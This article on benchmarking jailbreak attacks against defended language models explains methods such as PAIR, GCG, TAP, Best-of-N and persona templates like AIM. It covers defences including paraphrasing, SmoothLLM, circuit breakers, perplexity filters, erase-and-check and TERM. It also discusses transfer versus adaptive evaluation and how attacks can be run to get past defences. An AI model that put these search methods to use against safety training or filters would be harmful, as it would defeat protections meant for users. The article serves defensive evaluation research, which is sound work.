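# Benchmarking jailbreak attacks against defended language models

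## What is being compared when a defended model is attacked?

A jailbreak attack is a procedure that searches for prompts that make a language model produce content it is meant to refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things such as phishing, weapons and harassment, often by fine-tuning them on human preferences between possible answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This training usually works on plainly worded requests, at least in recent models, but works less well on oddly worded ones.

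Researchers run these attacks to find out how well a model resists them. Since 2023 they have also proposed many defences, which sit in front of the model, around it or inside its weights. A benchmark takes a set of harmful requests, runs one or more attacks against one or more models, with or without a defence, and reports the share of requests that ended in a harmful answer. This single number depends on both the attack and the defended model.

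### The search and the prompts it finds

In everyday use "jailbreak" can mean the prompt that gets the harmful answer or the method that found the prompt. Anyone measuring attacks has to keep the two apart. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an automated attack, shows the method clearly. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe it as a loop:

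1. An attacker model, which is a second language model, writes a candidate prompt for a given harmful goal.
2. The target answers the prompt. The target is whatever the attack runs against, either a bare model or a model together with its defence.
3. A judge scores the answer. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model.
4. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the prompt, the answer and the score go back to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate.

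The loop ends at the first success or when the tries run out. By default, PAIR runs 30 loops in parallel with at most three rounds each, so it sends the target no more than 90 prompts per request. The attacker model keeps the whole history of its loop, while the target receives each prompt without that history. The wording of the final prompt therefore depends on the answers of one particular target. Using a different target in step 2 changes those answers and the path of the search.

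A saved prompt is also less dependable than the search that found it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that text prompts that had worked once on models of that year worked only about 30% of the time when the same model was sampled again with ordinary randomness, with rates of 46% for Claude Sonnet and about 15% for Gemini Pro. A transfer evaluation sends saved prompts to a different target, such as the same model with a defence added, while a direct evaluation runs the whole search again on that target.

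Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an open benchmark built on 100 harmful requests, write the attacker's task in one line:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here G is the harmful goal, P is a prompt of any length, LLM(P) is the response to it, and JUDGE decides whether that response fulfils the goal. The formula does not restrict how P was produced or how many tries it took. It also works for a defended model if LLM(P) is the final output after the defence has been applied. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) draw the evaluation pipeline this way in *HarmBench*, another widely used benchmark, with "model + defense" as a single box that takes prompts and returns completions.

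The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, give the simplest form:

ASR = Σ I(Q_d) / |D|

D is the set of requests, Q_d is the attempt on request number d, and I is 1 if the judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 if it does not. With 37 successes on 100 requests, the ASR is 37%. Papers differ over what counts as one attempt and which judge to trust, and both choices affect the result. The ASR also depends on the behaviour, the attack method and the target, so it does not describe an attack or a model alone. Mazeika and colleagues include all three in HarmBench's notation, ASR(y, g, f), where y is the behaviour, g the attack method and f the target.

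A high ASR may partly reflect how often the model complies with harmful requests without any attack. Luo and Han included a baseline of plain harmful requests. With up to 80 queries per request, these succeeded on 98% of goals against Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, and on 9% against Claude Sonnet 4. One attack in their tests reached 75% on Vicuna with the same query limit, which is worse than repeating the plain request.

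### Where a defence can sit

The undefended model is the model before the defence under test is added. It may well have had ordinary safety training. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses "unprotected" for models that may have had such training. A further defence can then be added in one of three places.

A preprocessing defence rewrites the prompt before it reaches the model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested paraphrasing: GPT-3.5 reworded each prompt, and the model under test received only the new wording. A paraphrase should preserve the meaning of an ordinary instruction but change the exact string of tokens (word fragments) that an optimised attack depends on. On Vicuna-7B, paraphrasing cut the attack's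 ASR from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for bare requests with no attack. On Alpaca-7B it cut ASR only from 96% to 88%, but Alpaca complied with 95% of the bare requests anyway, so the attack had little effect for paraphrasing to remove. Paraphrasing also lowered answer quality on harmless instructions by about 10%, and by more on one model. The models tested were all small ones from 2023, and the search that produced the attack prompts did not take the paraphraser into account.

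A wrapper defence is code around the model that decides whether and how often to call it and what to return. SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, starts from the observation that machine-optimised attack strings are fragile, since changing a tenth of the characters was often enough to disarm them on the models of the day. The defence works as follows:

- It makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly alters a set percentage of the characters in each.
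- The model answers all N copies, and a judge inside the defence marks each answer as jailbroken or not.
- The defence takes a majority vote and returns one answer, picked at random from those that agree with the vote.

An attacker who sends SmoothLLM one prompt makes one target call, meaning one request to the complete target. With N = 10, the setting in JailbreakBench, the model generates ten answers for that call.

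A hardened checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that has had further training to resist jailbreaks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train the model to change its internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes while reading and writing text. On harmful text, one loss term pushes these representations towards being orthogonal to (sharing no direction with) those of the original model, which disrupts the answer as the model generates it. On ordinary conversations and refusals, a second loss term keeps the representations close to the original model's. The trained model needs no extra code, and users load its weights like those of any other model. For GCG, an attack described below, the reported ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. A month later, Schwinn (2024) argued in *Revisiting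 the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the paper's robustness claims may be too optimistic.

The names for these categories are not settled. Many authors call anything that acts at inference, meaning while the model is in use, a "wrapper". In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues apply the word to both SmoothLLM and perplexity filtering, which detects prompts that read as improbable text. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, define a wrapper defence as a function that preprocesses inputs, which includes paraphrasers but excludes output filters. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) distinguishes defences that adjust only the prompt from those that fine-tune only the model. Separating preprocessing from wrapping also helps in testing, because a paraphraser changes what the model reads, whereas a wrapper can change how many times the model runs and which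 answer is returned.

Some defences are hard to classify because they intervene inside the model during generation but leave its saved weights unchanged. According to *SafeAligner* (2024), SafeDecoding adjusts the probabilities of output tokens with the help of a specially trained expert model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt and combines the results. Sources classify such defences differently. HarmBench puts constrained inference among the "system-level" defences, outside the model. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places decoding-time constraints at the model level, and Luo and Han treat intervention at inference as a separate stage. With SafeDecoding or smoothed embeddings, anyone who copies the weights and runs them without the extra code gets the undefended model, so in practice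 these methods are closer to wrappers than to hardened checkpoints.

### Access, and the attacks that recur

An attacker with white-box access can use the target's weights and gradients (a gradient shows how a small change to the input would shift the output). An attacker with black-box access sends inputs and reads outputs. Luo and Han define black-box strictly, to mean that the attacker sees only the output text and not the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Access to a defended target can be mixed, and Jain and colleagues call the setting gray-box when key parts, such as the weights of a filter or a paraphraser, stay hidden. Calling an attack on a defended model "white-box" is therefore incomplete, because the term may describe access to the model but not to the defence.

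A handful of attacks turn up in nearly every comparison:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), appends a short string to the request and improves it token by token, combining gradient guidance with random search. It needs white-box access and is expensive, at about 256,000 model queries per request in its usual configuration.
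- PAIR, the loop described above, has an attacker model rewrite the prompt in readable language after each failure. Black-box access is enough.
- TAP, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, also relies on an attacker model with black-box access, but branches into several rewrites at a time and discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target.
- Best-of-N applies random variations to a request, such as changes to its characters, and keeps sampling. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reduces this family of attacks to two parts: an encoding that turns the request into a prompt, and a search that draws N samples and keeps the first success.
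- Fixed templates are ready-made texts with a slot for the harmful request. They involve no search at the time of the test, although somebody searched by hand when writing them.

Templates that depend on a well-known trick become less effective over time. In Luo and Han's tests, templates that ask the model to play a persona did worse on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than the plain request. Templates that disguise the request as another task still worked. The best reached 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 queries allowed per request.

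### Ranking attacks and ranking defences

A results table with attacks down the side and targets across the top can be used to compare either attacks or defences. To test whether one attack is stronger than another, the experimenter holds the target fixed and reads down a column; to test whether one defence is safer than another, the experimenter holds the attack fixed and reads along a row. Luo and Han note in their definition of attack success rate (ASR) that a higher value can mean a more effective attack or a less effective defence. Xu and colleagues use separate metrics, with ASR for attacks and, for defences, the share of malicious prompts that get past the defence. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published ASR comparisons often fail to support either kind of conclusion.

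Suppose an experimenter runs two attacks from scratch on three targets, using the same 100 requests, judge and number of tries each time. The numbers are invented.

| | Undefended model | Model with defence A | Model with defence B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack X | 80% | 30% | 45% |
| Attack Y | 60% | 25% | 10% |

The table settles which attack is stronger, at least for these targets. X beats Y in every column.

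These results do not settle which defence is safer. Defence A has the lower attack success rate (ASR) against attack X, at 30% to B's 45%, but B has the lower ASR against attack Y, at 10% to A's 25%. Both average 27.5%. Luo and Han's summary measure, the average percentage by which a defence reduces each attack's ASR, slightly favours B, at 64% to 60%. A defender who expects attackers to use whichever attack works best would prefer A, because its highest ASR is lower. That preference may not hold if attackers can try both attacks on every request. A would then let through between 30% and 55% of requests and B between 45% and 55%, depending on how many requests succeed under both attacks, which the ASRs do not show.

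Adding a third attack to the table doesn't change how attacks X and Y compare, but it can overturn the ranking of the defences. If the new attack got through A on 90% of requests, A's earlier numbers would be irrelevant to anyone who has to rely on it, because a defence's low ASR only applies to the attacks tried.

Real tables behave like the invented one. In JailbreakBench, a well-known template beat PAIR on Vicuna by 90% to 69% and lost to it on GPT-3.5 by 0% to 71%. Those are models of 2023, but later ones show similar reversals. In Luo and Han's tests, ReNeLLM, another attack that has a language model write the prompts, reached 87% on GPT-4o against 36% for TAP, while on Claude Sonnet 4 TAP was ahead by 17% to 12%. (With 100 requests that last gap is five requests, so it may not mean much.)

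The ranking of defences can reverse in the same way. In JailbreakBench's results for Vicuna, GCG had a 3% success rate against the perplexity filter and 17% against Erase-and-Check, which runs a safety check on versions of the prompt with pieces deleted. PAIR's success rate was 69% against the filter and zero against Erase-and-Check. PAIR writes fluent text, so a filter for improbable text has little to catch. Chao and colleagues obtained all four figures by reusing prompts that each attack had found on undefended Vicuna. The figures therefore show how each defence handles a fixed set of prompts from each attack, and neither attack searched for prompts against the defended model.

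## What does reusing old jailbreak prompts measure?

Those four figures come from a transfer evaluation, which has four steps:

1. Run the attack against the undefended model, one harmful request at a time.
2. Save the prompt that the attack ends with for each request, together with the model's response and the judge's verdict.
3. Add the defence and send each saved prompt to the defended target.
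4. Judge the new responses and compute the ASR again.

If the defended target refuses a prompt in step 3, the attack has no chance to rewrite it.

### The JailbreakBench results

JailbreakBench makes it easy to reuse old prompts because Chao and colleagues publish the attack prompts along with the requests. The 100 requests are split evenly among ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as malware, fraud and privacy. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 requests and took the rest from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and from a 2023 competition whose requests later went into HarmBench. The published record of a successful attack includes the prompt, the response, the number of queries and the verdict. The models decode greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, so a saved prompt should get the same answer when someone sends it again.

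The benchmark's four attacks are PAIR, GCG, AIM and "Prompt with RS". AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") is a persona template that was the most popular on a public website for jailbreak prompts. "Prompt with RS" combines a ready-made template with a suffix found by random search. The four models, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023 and early 2024. GCG needs gradients, which OpenAI does not offer for its models, so Chao and colleagues optimised the suffixes elsewhere and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For those two models, even the undefended GCG figures come from transferred prompts.

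PAIR's prompts for Vicuna, which worked on 69% of requests both without a defence and with the perplexity filter, still worked on 55% with SmoothLLM in place. In an appendix, Chao and colleagues repeat the procedure with two simple preprocessing defences. Synonym Substitution swaps words for synonyms, and Remove Non-Dictionary deletes words that are not in a dictionary. Some of the results:

| Attack and model | Undefended | Synonym Substitution | Remove Non-Dictionary |
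| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 69% | 22% | 61% |
| PAIR, GPT-3.5 | 71% | 21% | 18% |
| GCG, Vicuna | 80% | 11% | 18% |
| GCG, Llama-2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, GPT-4 | 4% | 15% | 2% |
| AIM template, Vicuna | 90% | 17% | 89% |
| Prompt with RS, Vicuna | 89% | 2% | 91% |
| Prompt with RS, Llama-2 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

In two cells, the attack succeeds more often with the defence than without it. The rise from 89% to 91% is probably noise, since Chao and colleagues report differences of one to three points between running some open models locally and through a hosting service. The rise from 4% to 15% for GCG on GPT-4 is too large for that, and they do not explain it. Apart from noise, the defended ASR can exceed the undefended one only if the saved set includes prompts that failed the first time, so a paper should state which prompts it kept.

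### Why the result is only a lower bound

Chao and colleagues themselves caution that this procedure gives only a lower bound on worst-case success, meaning the success of an attacker who finds the best prompt for the defended target. The reason is simple. For request number d, let p_d be the saved prompt. Let S_d(P) be 1 if prompt P gets a harmful answer from the defended target and 0 if it does not. Then

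S_d(p_d) ≤ max over all P of S_d(P)

because the saved prompt is one of the prompts that the maximum covers. Averaging both sides over the requests gives

transfer ASR ≤ worst-case ASR.

This assumes that the judge does not mistake harmless answers for harmful ones and that the target is deterministic. SmoothLLM alters characters at random, so S_d(P) has to be a probability for that defence, and the inequality then holds on average.

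A saved prompt that works therefore shows that the defended target can be jailbroken on that request, while a failure shows only that one prompt doesn't work. SmoothLLM's 55% means that an attacker can succeed on at least 55 of the 100 requests, and might succeed on some of the other 45 with different prompts.

The true figure could be far above this lower bound, and there is good reason to expect a large gap. PAIR stops at its first success, which on undefended Vicuna is a prompt that gets past Vicuna's own training. Nothing in the search favours wordings that also survive SmoothLLM's random character changes. If SmoothLLM had been running during the search, a prompt that broke under those changes would have counted as a failure, and the attacker model would have tried another. A direct evaluation also gives only a lower bound, since no search tries every prompt, but its search responds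 to the defence.

Lower bounds on attack success also cannot show which defence is stronger. Suppose saved prompts succeed on 5% of requests with defence A and on 20% with defence B. The worst-case success rate could still be 90% for A and 20% for B. A's rate may be low only because A changes the input in a way that happens to break these prompts.

### Attacks that had already failed

GCG on Llama-2 has an ASR of 3% with no defence added, and both defences in the table bring it to 0%. This is weak evidence of protection, because there were only three successes to remove. If a defence had no real effect and each changed outcome were equally likely to go either way, three changes would all be from success to failure one time in eight.

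When an attack rarely succeeds against an undefended model, no defence can reduce its attack success rate (ASR) by much. This floor effect is common in JailbreakBench, where six of the 16 combinations of attack and model have an undefended ASR of 4% or less. AIM, for instance, fails on every request against Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results for those models can't be used to judge how well any defence blocks it.

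Prompt with RS succeeded on 90% of requests against undefended Llama-2 and on none with either of the two defences. This zero is informative because about 90 working prompts stopped working, compared with three for GCG. It is still a lower bound on what the attack could achieve, and a search that took account of the dictionary check might do much better. Averaging over attacks hides the difference between Prompt with RS and GCG. The four undefended ASRs on Llama-2 average about 23%, nearly all of it from Prompt with RS, so a fall in the average to zero would mostly reflect that one attack.

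Other papers also show floor effects. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that keeps the model's internal activations within a normal range. The defence blocked 100% of attempts on Llama-2 by AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, but the undefended model already blocked 98%. The test set had 50 requests, so the difference is one prompt.

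If a table reports only defended ASRs, readers can't tell whether a low figure comes from a strong defence or a weak attack. Reporting the undefended ASR next to each defended one is enough to reveal a weak attack.

### A drop with no known cause

PAIR has no floor problem against GPT-3.5, where its ASR was 71% undefended and 17% with the perplexity filter. But the same kind of filter left PAIR's ASR on Vicuna unchanged at 69%, so the drop on GPT-3.5 may not mean that the filter works well there.

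The filter scores every prompt with Vicuna-13B, whichever model it protects, and blocks those that score higher than every plain request in the benchmark. To explain the drop, the filter would have to block at least 54 of the 71 prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 and none of the 69 that worked on Vicuna. This is possible because PAIR searched separately on each model, so the prompts differ, but it would be surprising because by default the same attacker model writes both sets.

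The appendix results suggest that the filter was not the reason PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 was only 17%. The rate was similar with two other defences, at 21% with Synonym Substitution and 18% with Remove Non-Dictionary. On Vicuna, the same three defences left PAIR at 22%, 61% and 69%. Defences that differ this much on one model would not normally be within four points of each other on another. Many of the saved prompts may have stopped working on GPT-3.5 by the time of the second run, regardless of the defence.

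Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5% after the prompts were released, probably because of safety patches. The original figure for GPT-3.5 was 47%. Anyone who added a useless defence after the patches and compared the result with the published 47% would have credited the defence with a drop of about 42 points.

The appendices give no such explanation for PAIR. An earlier version of the paper, which used a different judge, has the same pattern. With the filter, PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 15% on GPT-3.5 but only from 82% to 81% on Vicuna. A one-off error is therefore unlikely, but the published numbers could result from the filter blocking the prompts, a change in the model, or both.

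Sending the saved prompts to GPT-3.5 without the filter, on the same day as the filtered run, would show whether the filter lowered PAIR's success rate. If PAIR still succeeds about 70% of the time, the filter caused the drop. If it succeeds about 20% of the time, the filter did almost nothing. This control takes 100 extra calls to the target model, and any transfer evaluation on a model behind a company's interface needs one, because the company can change the model between the two runs. JailbreakBench's leaderboard automatically records evaluation dates for new submissions, which at least shows how far apart two runs were.

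### What reused prompts are good for

One argument for transfer evaluation is that it takes little compute. Replaying 100 saved prompts takes 100 target calls, a tiny fraction of what GCG uses on a single request. A small research group can test a new defence against several attacks in an afternoon, and another group can send the same prompts to check the result. A fresh search with PAIR is harder to repeat exactly because its attacker model samples rewrites at random.

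The comparison is also paired, because each request contributes two outcomes for the same prompt, one with the defence and one without. If an experimenter ran PAIR twice instead, part of any change could come from the second search finding better or worse rewrites. Pairing can also reduce the standard error. Under SmoothLLM, PAIR's success rate fell from 69% to 55%. If those figures came from separate samples of 100 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the 14-point drop would be only just distinguishable from chance. If they came from the same 100 prompts, and SmoothLLM stopped 14 that had worked without making any failed prompt succeed, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. This benefit is available only when a paper reports the outcome for each request, because the two totals do not show how many prompts changed in each direction.

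Testing with saved prompts also matches how some attackers behave. Many people who want to jailbreak a model will copy a prompt from a website and give up if it fails. A company that wants to know whether a new filter stops the prompts now circulating should test exactly those prompts. For a fixed template such as AIM, transfer and direct evaluation are equivalent, because the template involves no search that a defence could influence.

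Finally, if reused prompts get past a defence, no stronger attack is needed to show that it fails on them. PAIR's prompts for Vicuna, for example, got past the perplexity filter even though the search that produced them was run without it. Transfer evaluation therefore works well as a first screen, and researchers can drop a defence that fails it before running a full search.

A good result shows only that a defence stops a stated share of a stated set of prompts. It does not show that the defended model is robust, or that "PAIR succeeds on only 17% of requests against the defended model", because PAIR is a search and nobody ran it against that model. The difference between these claims can be large. In 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences with attacks fitted to each, and most failed, although the attack success rates first reported for many of them were near zero. Chao and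 colleagues call adaptive attacks the "gold standard" for testing robustness, and their software lets an attack query a defended model directly.

### The TERM evaluation

Defence papers still rely on shared prompt sets. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that acts while the model writes its answer. At one layer of the network, TERM measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text and compares this with the spread while it was reading the prompt. If the spread stays unusually wide, a running score C between 0 and 1 rises. TERM then multiplies what that layer adds to the model's internal representation by 1 − βC, where β is a fixed setting and the multiplier cannot fall below −1. A high score can therefore shrink or reverse the layer's contribution, but the saved weights do not change.

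Dang and colleagues test seven attacks, including AIM, AutoDAN, GCG and ReNeLLM, on three models from 2024. They report the defence success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that the target blocks. Averaged over the attacks, this rate rises from 38% to 97% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 98% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 89% on Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they use the same attack prompts with every defence and with none, which is a sound way to ensure that differences come from the defence and not the choice of prompts. It also means that no attack searched for prompts separately against each defence.

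Dang and colleagues do not name the model on which the GCG and AutoDAN prompts were optimised. Their evaluation follows that of *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tested an earlier defence with the same seven attacks on the same three models. Zhao and colleagues put 100 AdvBench requests into the AIM template and used a toolkit called EasyJailbreak to create the prompts for the other six attacks. They do not name the model used for optimisation either.

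The two papers report the same results in almost every cell for the undefended models and the seven older defences. In the one clear exception, *AdaSteer* has 67% where *TERM* has 22%. The 67% looks like a misprint, because the average printed in both papers fits only the 22%. The agreement could come from rerunning the same prompts with greedy decoding or from copying the earlier table. Either way, the prompts behind those rows very likely date from April 2025 or earlier, before TERM. If the TERM row also uses them, as the description in *TERM* implies, they cannot have been adapted to TERM.

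Undefended Llama-3.1-8B blocks 60% of the GCG prompts, and adding TERM raises that to 100%. This doesn't show that TERM would also block new GCG prompts optimized against the protected model.

In the tests on further models, two models again block most of the prompts without a defence, which leaves TERM little room to improve. Llama-3.2-3B goes from 95.0% blocked to 95.6% with TERM, and the whole gain comes from three points on ReNeLLM and one on Cipher, an attack that hides the request in code. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, goes from 94.6% to 95.6%. Gemma-3-4B blocks only 43% without TERM and 63% with it. Because the prompts are the same in both conditions, the comparison also shows where TERM does worse. On Qwen3-14B, it lowers the share of AutoDAN prompts blocked from 97% to 91%. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so the paper has no figure for GCG or AutoDAN with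 TERM running during the search.

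## How should an attack be run when the defence acts at inference?

Testing TERM directly would mean leaving it on while GCG or AutoDAN searches for an adversarial prompt. The same applies to any defence that acts at inference, whether it rewrites the prompt, wraps the model or changes how the model generates text. Every query in the search goes through the complete defended system, and the judge scores its output.

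D denotes the complete system. The attack chooses each new prompt using the results so far, (P₁, D(P₁)), …, (Pₜ, D(Pₜ)). It succeeds if JUDGE(D(P), G) = True for at least one prompt P it sent. In a transfer evaluation, the attack searches using LLM(P) and uses D(P) only for the final check.

Running an attack against the defended model takes little extra code if the attack needs only text, and the JailbreakBench software from Chao and colleagues already supports this. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tests an attack that tries several candidate prompts per round. It puts SmoothLLM in front of the model and scores the returned response as it would without the defence.

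### When the model reads a different prompt

A preprocessing defence rewrites the attack's prompt P as h(P), and the model answers h(P). The judge still compares the answer with the original request G, regardless of how the defence changed the prompt.

PAIR can be run unchanged against a paraphrasing defence. After a failure, its attacker model receives its own prompt and the target's answer to the paraphrase. This feedback is noisier than usual, since a refusal may be due to an unlucky paraphrase, but it comes from the defended system. Prompts that keep their meaning when paraphrased score higher, so the search moves towards them.

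GCG is harder to run against a paraphraser. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer with a chosen agreeable phrase. A paraphraser breaks this calculation because it outputs whole words, often sampled at random. Swapping one token in P may leave h(P) unchanged or alter it completely, so there is no useful gradient from the answer back to P. An experimenter can ignore the paraphraser and compute gradients as if the model read P, but GCG then optimises a string that the model never receives.

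A low ASR under these conditions may mean only that the attacker's search had no useful signal to guide it. Jain and colleagues note that preprocessing defences for image classifiers often stalled the attacker's optimiser, a failure known as gradient obfuscation, and that modified optimisers could get past such defences. Paraphrasing may have the same weakness. When Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the paraphraser and gave the attacker its weights, the optimiser behind GCG found an input that made the paraphraser return a ten-token attack string word for word. They expect this to be much harder when the paraphraser is hidden from the attacker.

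Three checks help to tell whether an attack failed because the defence is robust or because the search stalled. The experimenter can see whether the attack's objective improves over the run, try an attack that uses no gradients, and send the plain requests through the same defence. Jain and colleagues did the last of these when they added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's objective so that its prompts would pass a perplexity filter. As the penalty grew, GCG's success rate fell below that of the plain requests. An attacker can always send the plain request, so a result like this suggests that the optimiser is failing.

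The plain requests need to go through the defence because preprocessing can change how often they succeed. Jain and colleagues also tested retokenisation, which randomly breaks tokens into smaller pieces. On Vicuna-7B it cut the success of ready-made GCG prompts from 79% to 52%, but it raised the success of plain requests from 6% to 11%. The model had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokenisation and refused them less reliably when the tokens were broken up.

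A paraphraser can also fail in ways that testing each part separately would miss. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt and returned an apology, which the model under test then received as its prompt. It answered some harmless instructions instead of paraphrasing them, and Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Benchmark designers also have to specify how they count outright errors. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, a crash or an empty paraphrase produces a fixed refusal, so the attempt counts as a failure. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a defence that masks and rewrites parts of the prompt, and calculated its ASR without the 43 of 600 conversations that ended in errors.

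### Filters before and after the model

An input filter screens prompts before the model answers them. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt's tokens are under a language model and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues also tried a windowed version, which checks short stretches of text separately so that a long fluent passage can't mask a short run of gibberish. Averaged over five models, the basic filter blocked about 6% of harmless instructions and the windowed one about 9%.

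Erase-and-check looks for a harmful request hidden behind added text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe its simplest mode as follows:

1. A safety filter checks the whole prompt.
2. The procedure deletes the last token and checks what remains, then deletes another, up to a maximum of d tokens.
3. If the filter flags any version, the whole prompt counts as harmful.

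This guarantees that if the filter flags a plain request, it will also flag that request with up to d tokens appended, because one of the deletions recovers the plain request exactly. With Llama 2 as the filter, 92% of AdvBench requests had this protection. Kumar and colleagues could calculate the figure without running any attack, because it depends only on how the filter handles plain requests. They also describe modes that cover text inserted in the middle of the prompt or scattered through it, but the number of versions to check grows quickly. They therefore propose faster variants without the guarantee, such as RandEC, which checks a random sample of the versions.

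The guarantee does not cover attacks that rewrite the request, as PAIR does, because deleting text then cannot recover the original wording. The certified 92% therefore places no limit on PAIR's success rate, which can be measured only by running PAIR against the filtered model.

An output filter reads the model's answer. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* describes one example, PARDEN, which asks the model to repeat its own answer and treats a poor match as a sign of an attack.

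With any of these filters, a single prompt has to get through every stage, so measuring the stages separately can mislead. As Jain and colleagues increased the penalty on improbable text, more of GCG's prompts passed the filter but fewer of them jailbroke the model. A paper could report a high pass rate from one setting and a high jailbreak rate from another, even if few prompts did both.

Pratap and colleagues' results show why even a complete test needs a control. They sent 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, to six recent open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defence, four models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The perplexity filter flagged nothing at any of five thresholds, yet the attack success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% with the filter in place. Erase-and-check appeared to raise the rate on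 DeepSeek-R1 from zero to 11%. Neither defence could have caused these changes, because the perplexity filter never fired and erase-and-check can only block prompts, not turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Something else must have differed between the runs, and the gaps are larger than chance would usually produce.

This makes another of their findings doubtful. Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, and Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to the defence, but there was a change about as large with a filter that did nothing. Their evidence that the perplexity filter misses fluent prompts is much stronger, because it comes directly from the filter's output.

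### What the attacker can see

Someone attacking a filtered model may see the filter's score, only its verdict, or neither. With the score, the attacker can steadily adjust prompts towards ones the filter accepts. With only the verdict, the attacker can still tell whether the filter blocked a prompt or the prompt reached the model and failed there. If the system returns the same refusal in both cases, the attacker can't tell whether to make the prompt less conspicuous or more persuasive.

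Output filters make this worse. Suppose PAIR finds a prompt that makes the target model write a harmful answer, and the filter replaces the answer with a standard refusal. PAIR's judge gives the refusal the lowest score, so the attacker model may abandon a wording that worked on the target model but not on the filter. If the benchmark passes the hidden answer to PAIR, the attacker gets information a real user would not have. Counting the hidden answer as a success would ignore the filter.

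Researchers disagree about how much the attacker should know about the defence. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping key parts of it hidden, because commercial systems do so. Giving the attacker full knowledge is a stricter test, and its result does not depend on the defence staying secret. Either choice is reasonable if the paper states it, but a low ASR measured with the defence's verdicts hidden should not be used as evidence about an attacker who can see them.

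The judge that scores the attack should also differ from any judge inside the defence. If an output filter and the benchmark use the same classifier, every answer that passes the filter is scored as harmless, so the ASR is zero by construction, even if the classifier misses many harmful answers. When Chao and colleagues compared classifiers with human labels, the original Llama Guard, a 2023 model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, missed 61% of the harmful responses.

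SmoothLLM's internal judge can also mistake harmless replies for jailbreaks. In their tests with GCG, Robey and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a jailbreak. Heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and judges of this kind tend to count that reply as a jailbreak. A separate judge that evaluates the returned text would not count it as a success.

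The defence's settings must also stay fixed. For their main comparison, Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with several numbers of copies and several percentages of altered characters, then plotted the best-performing combination. But someone who deploys SmoothLLM has to choose these settings before an attack.

### Votes and repeated tries

SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if more than half of its copies produce one. With ten copies, at least six have to succeed. If each copy succeeds independently with probability p, and the internal judge makes no mistakes, the chance that the system gives way on one call is

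Pr(at least 6 of 10) = Σ C(10, t) pᵗ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵗ, for t from 6 to 10,

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. The values of p in the table are invented, and the other columns follow from the formula. The last column assumes that SmoothLLM draws new random changes at every call.

| Success per copy | One call | At least once in ten calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
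| 0.3 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A prompt that works on 30% of the altered copies gets past the defence about 5% of the time, but an attacker who sends it ten times, without searching for a better prompt, has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 5% and 38% for the same prompt on the same system, depending on how many attempts they allow.

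More copies help the defence only against weak prompts. With 20 copies, the attack's chance of success per call falls from 5% to 2% at p = 0.3, but it rises from 63% to 76% at p = 0.6. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general bound for this family of defences. Adding copies lowers how often the prompt must fail on a single altered copy for a given level of protection, but it must still fail often enough.

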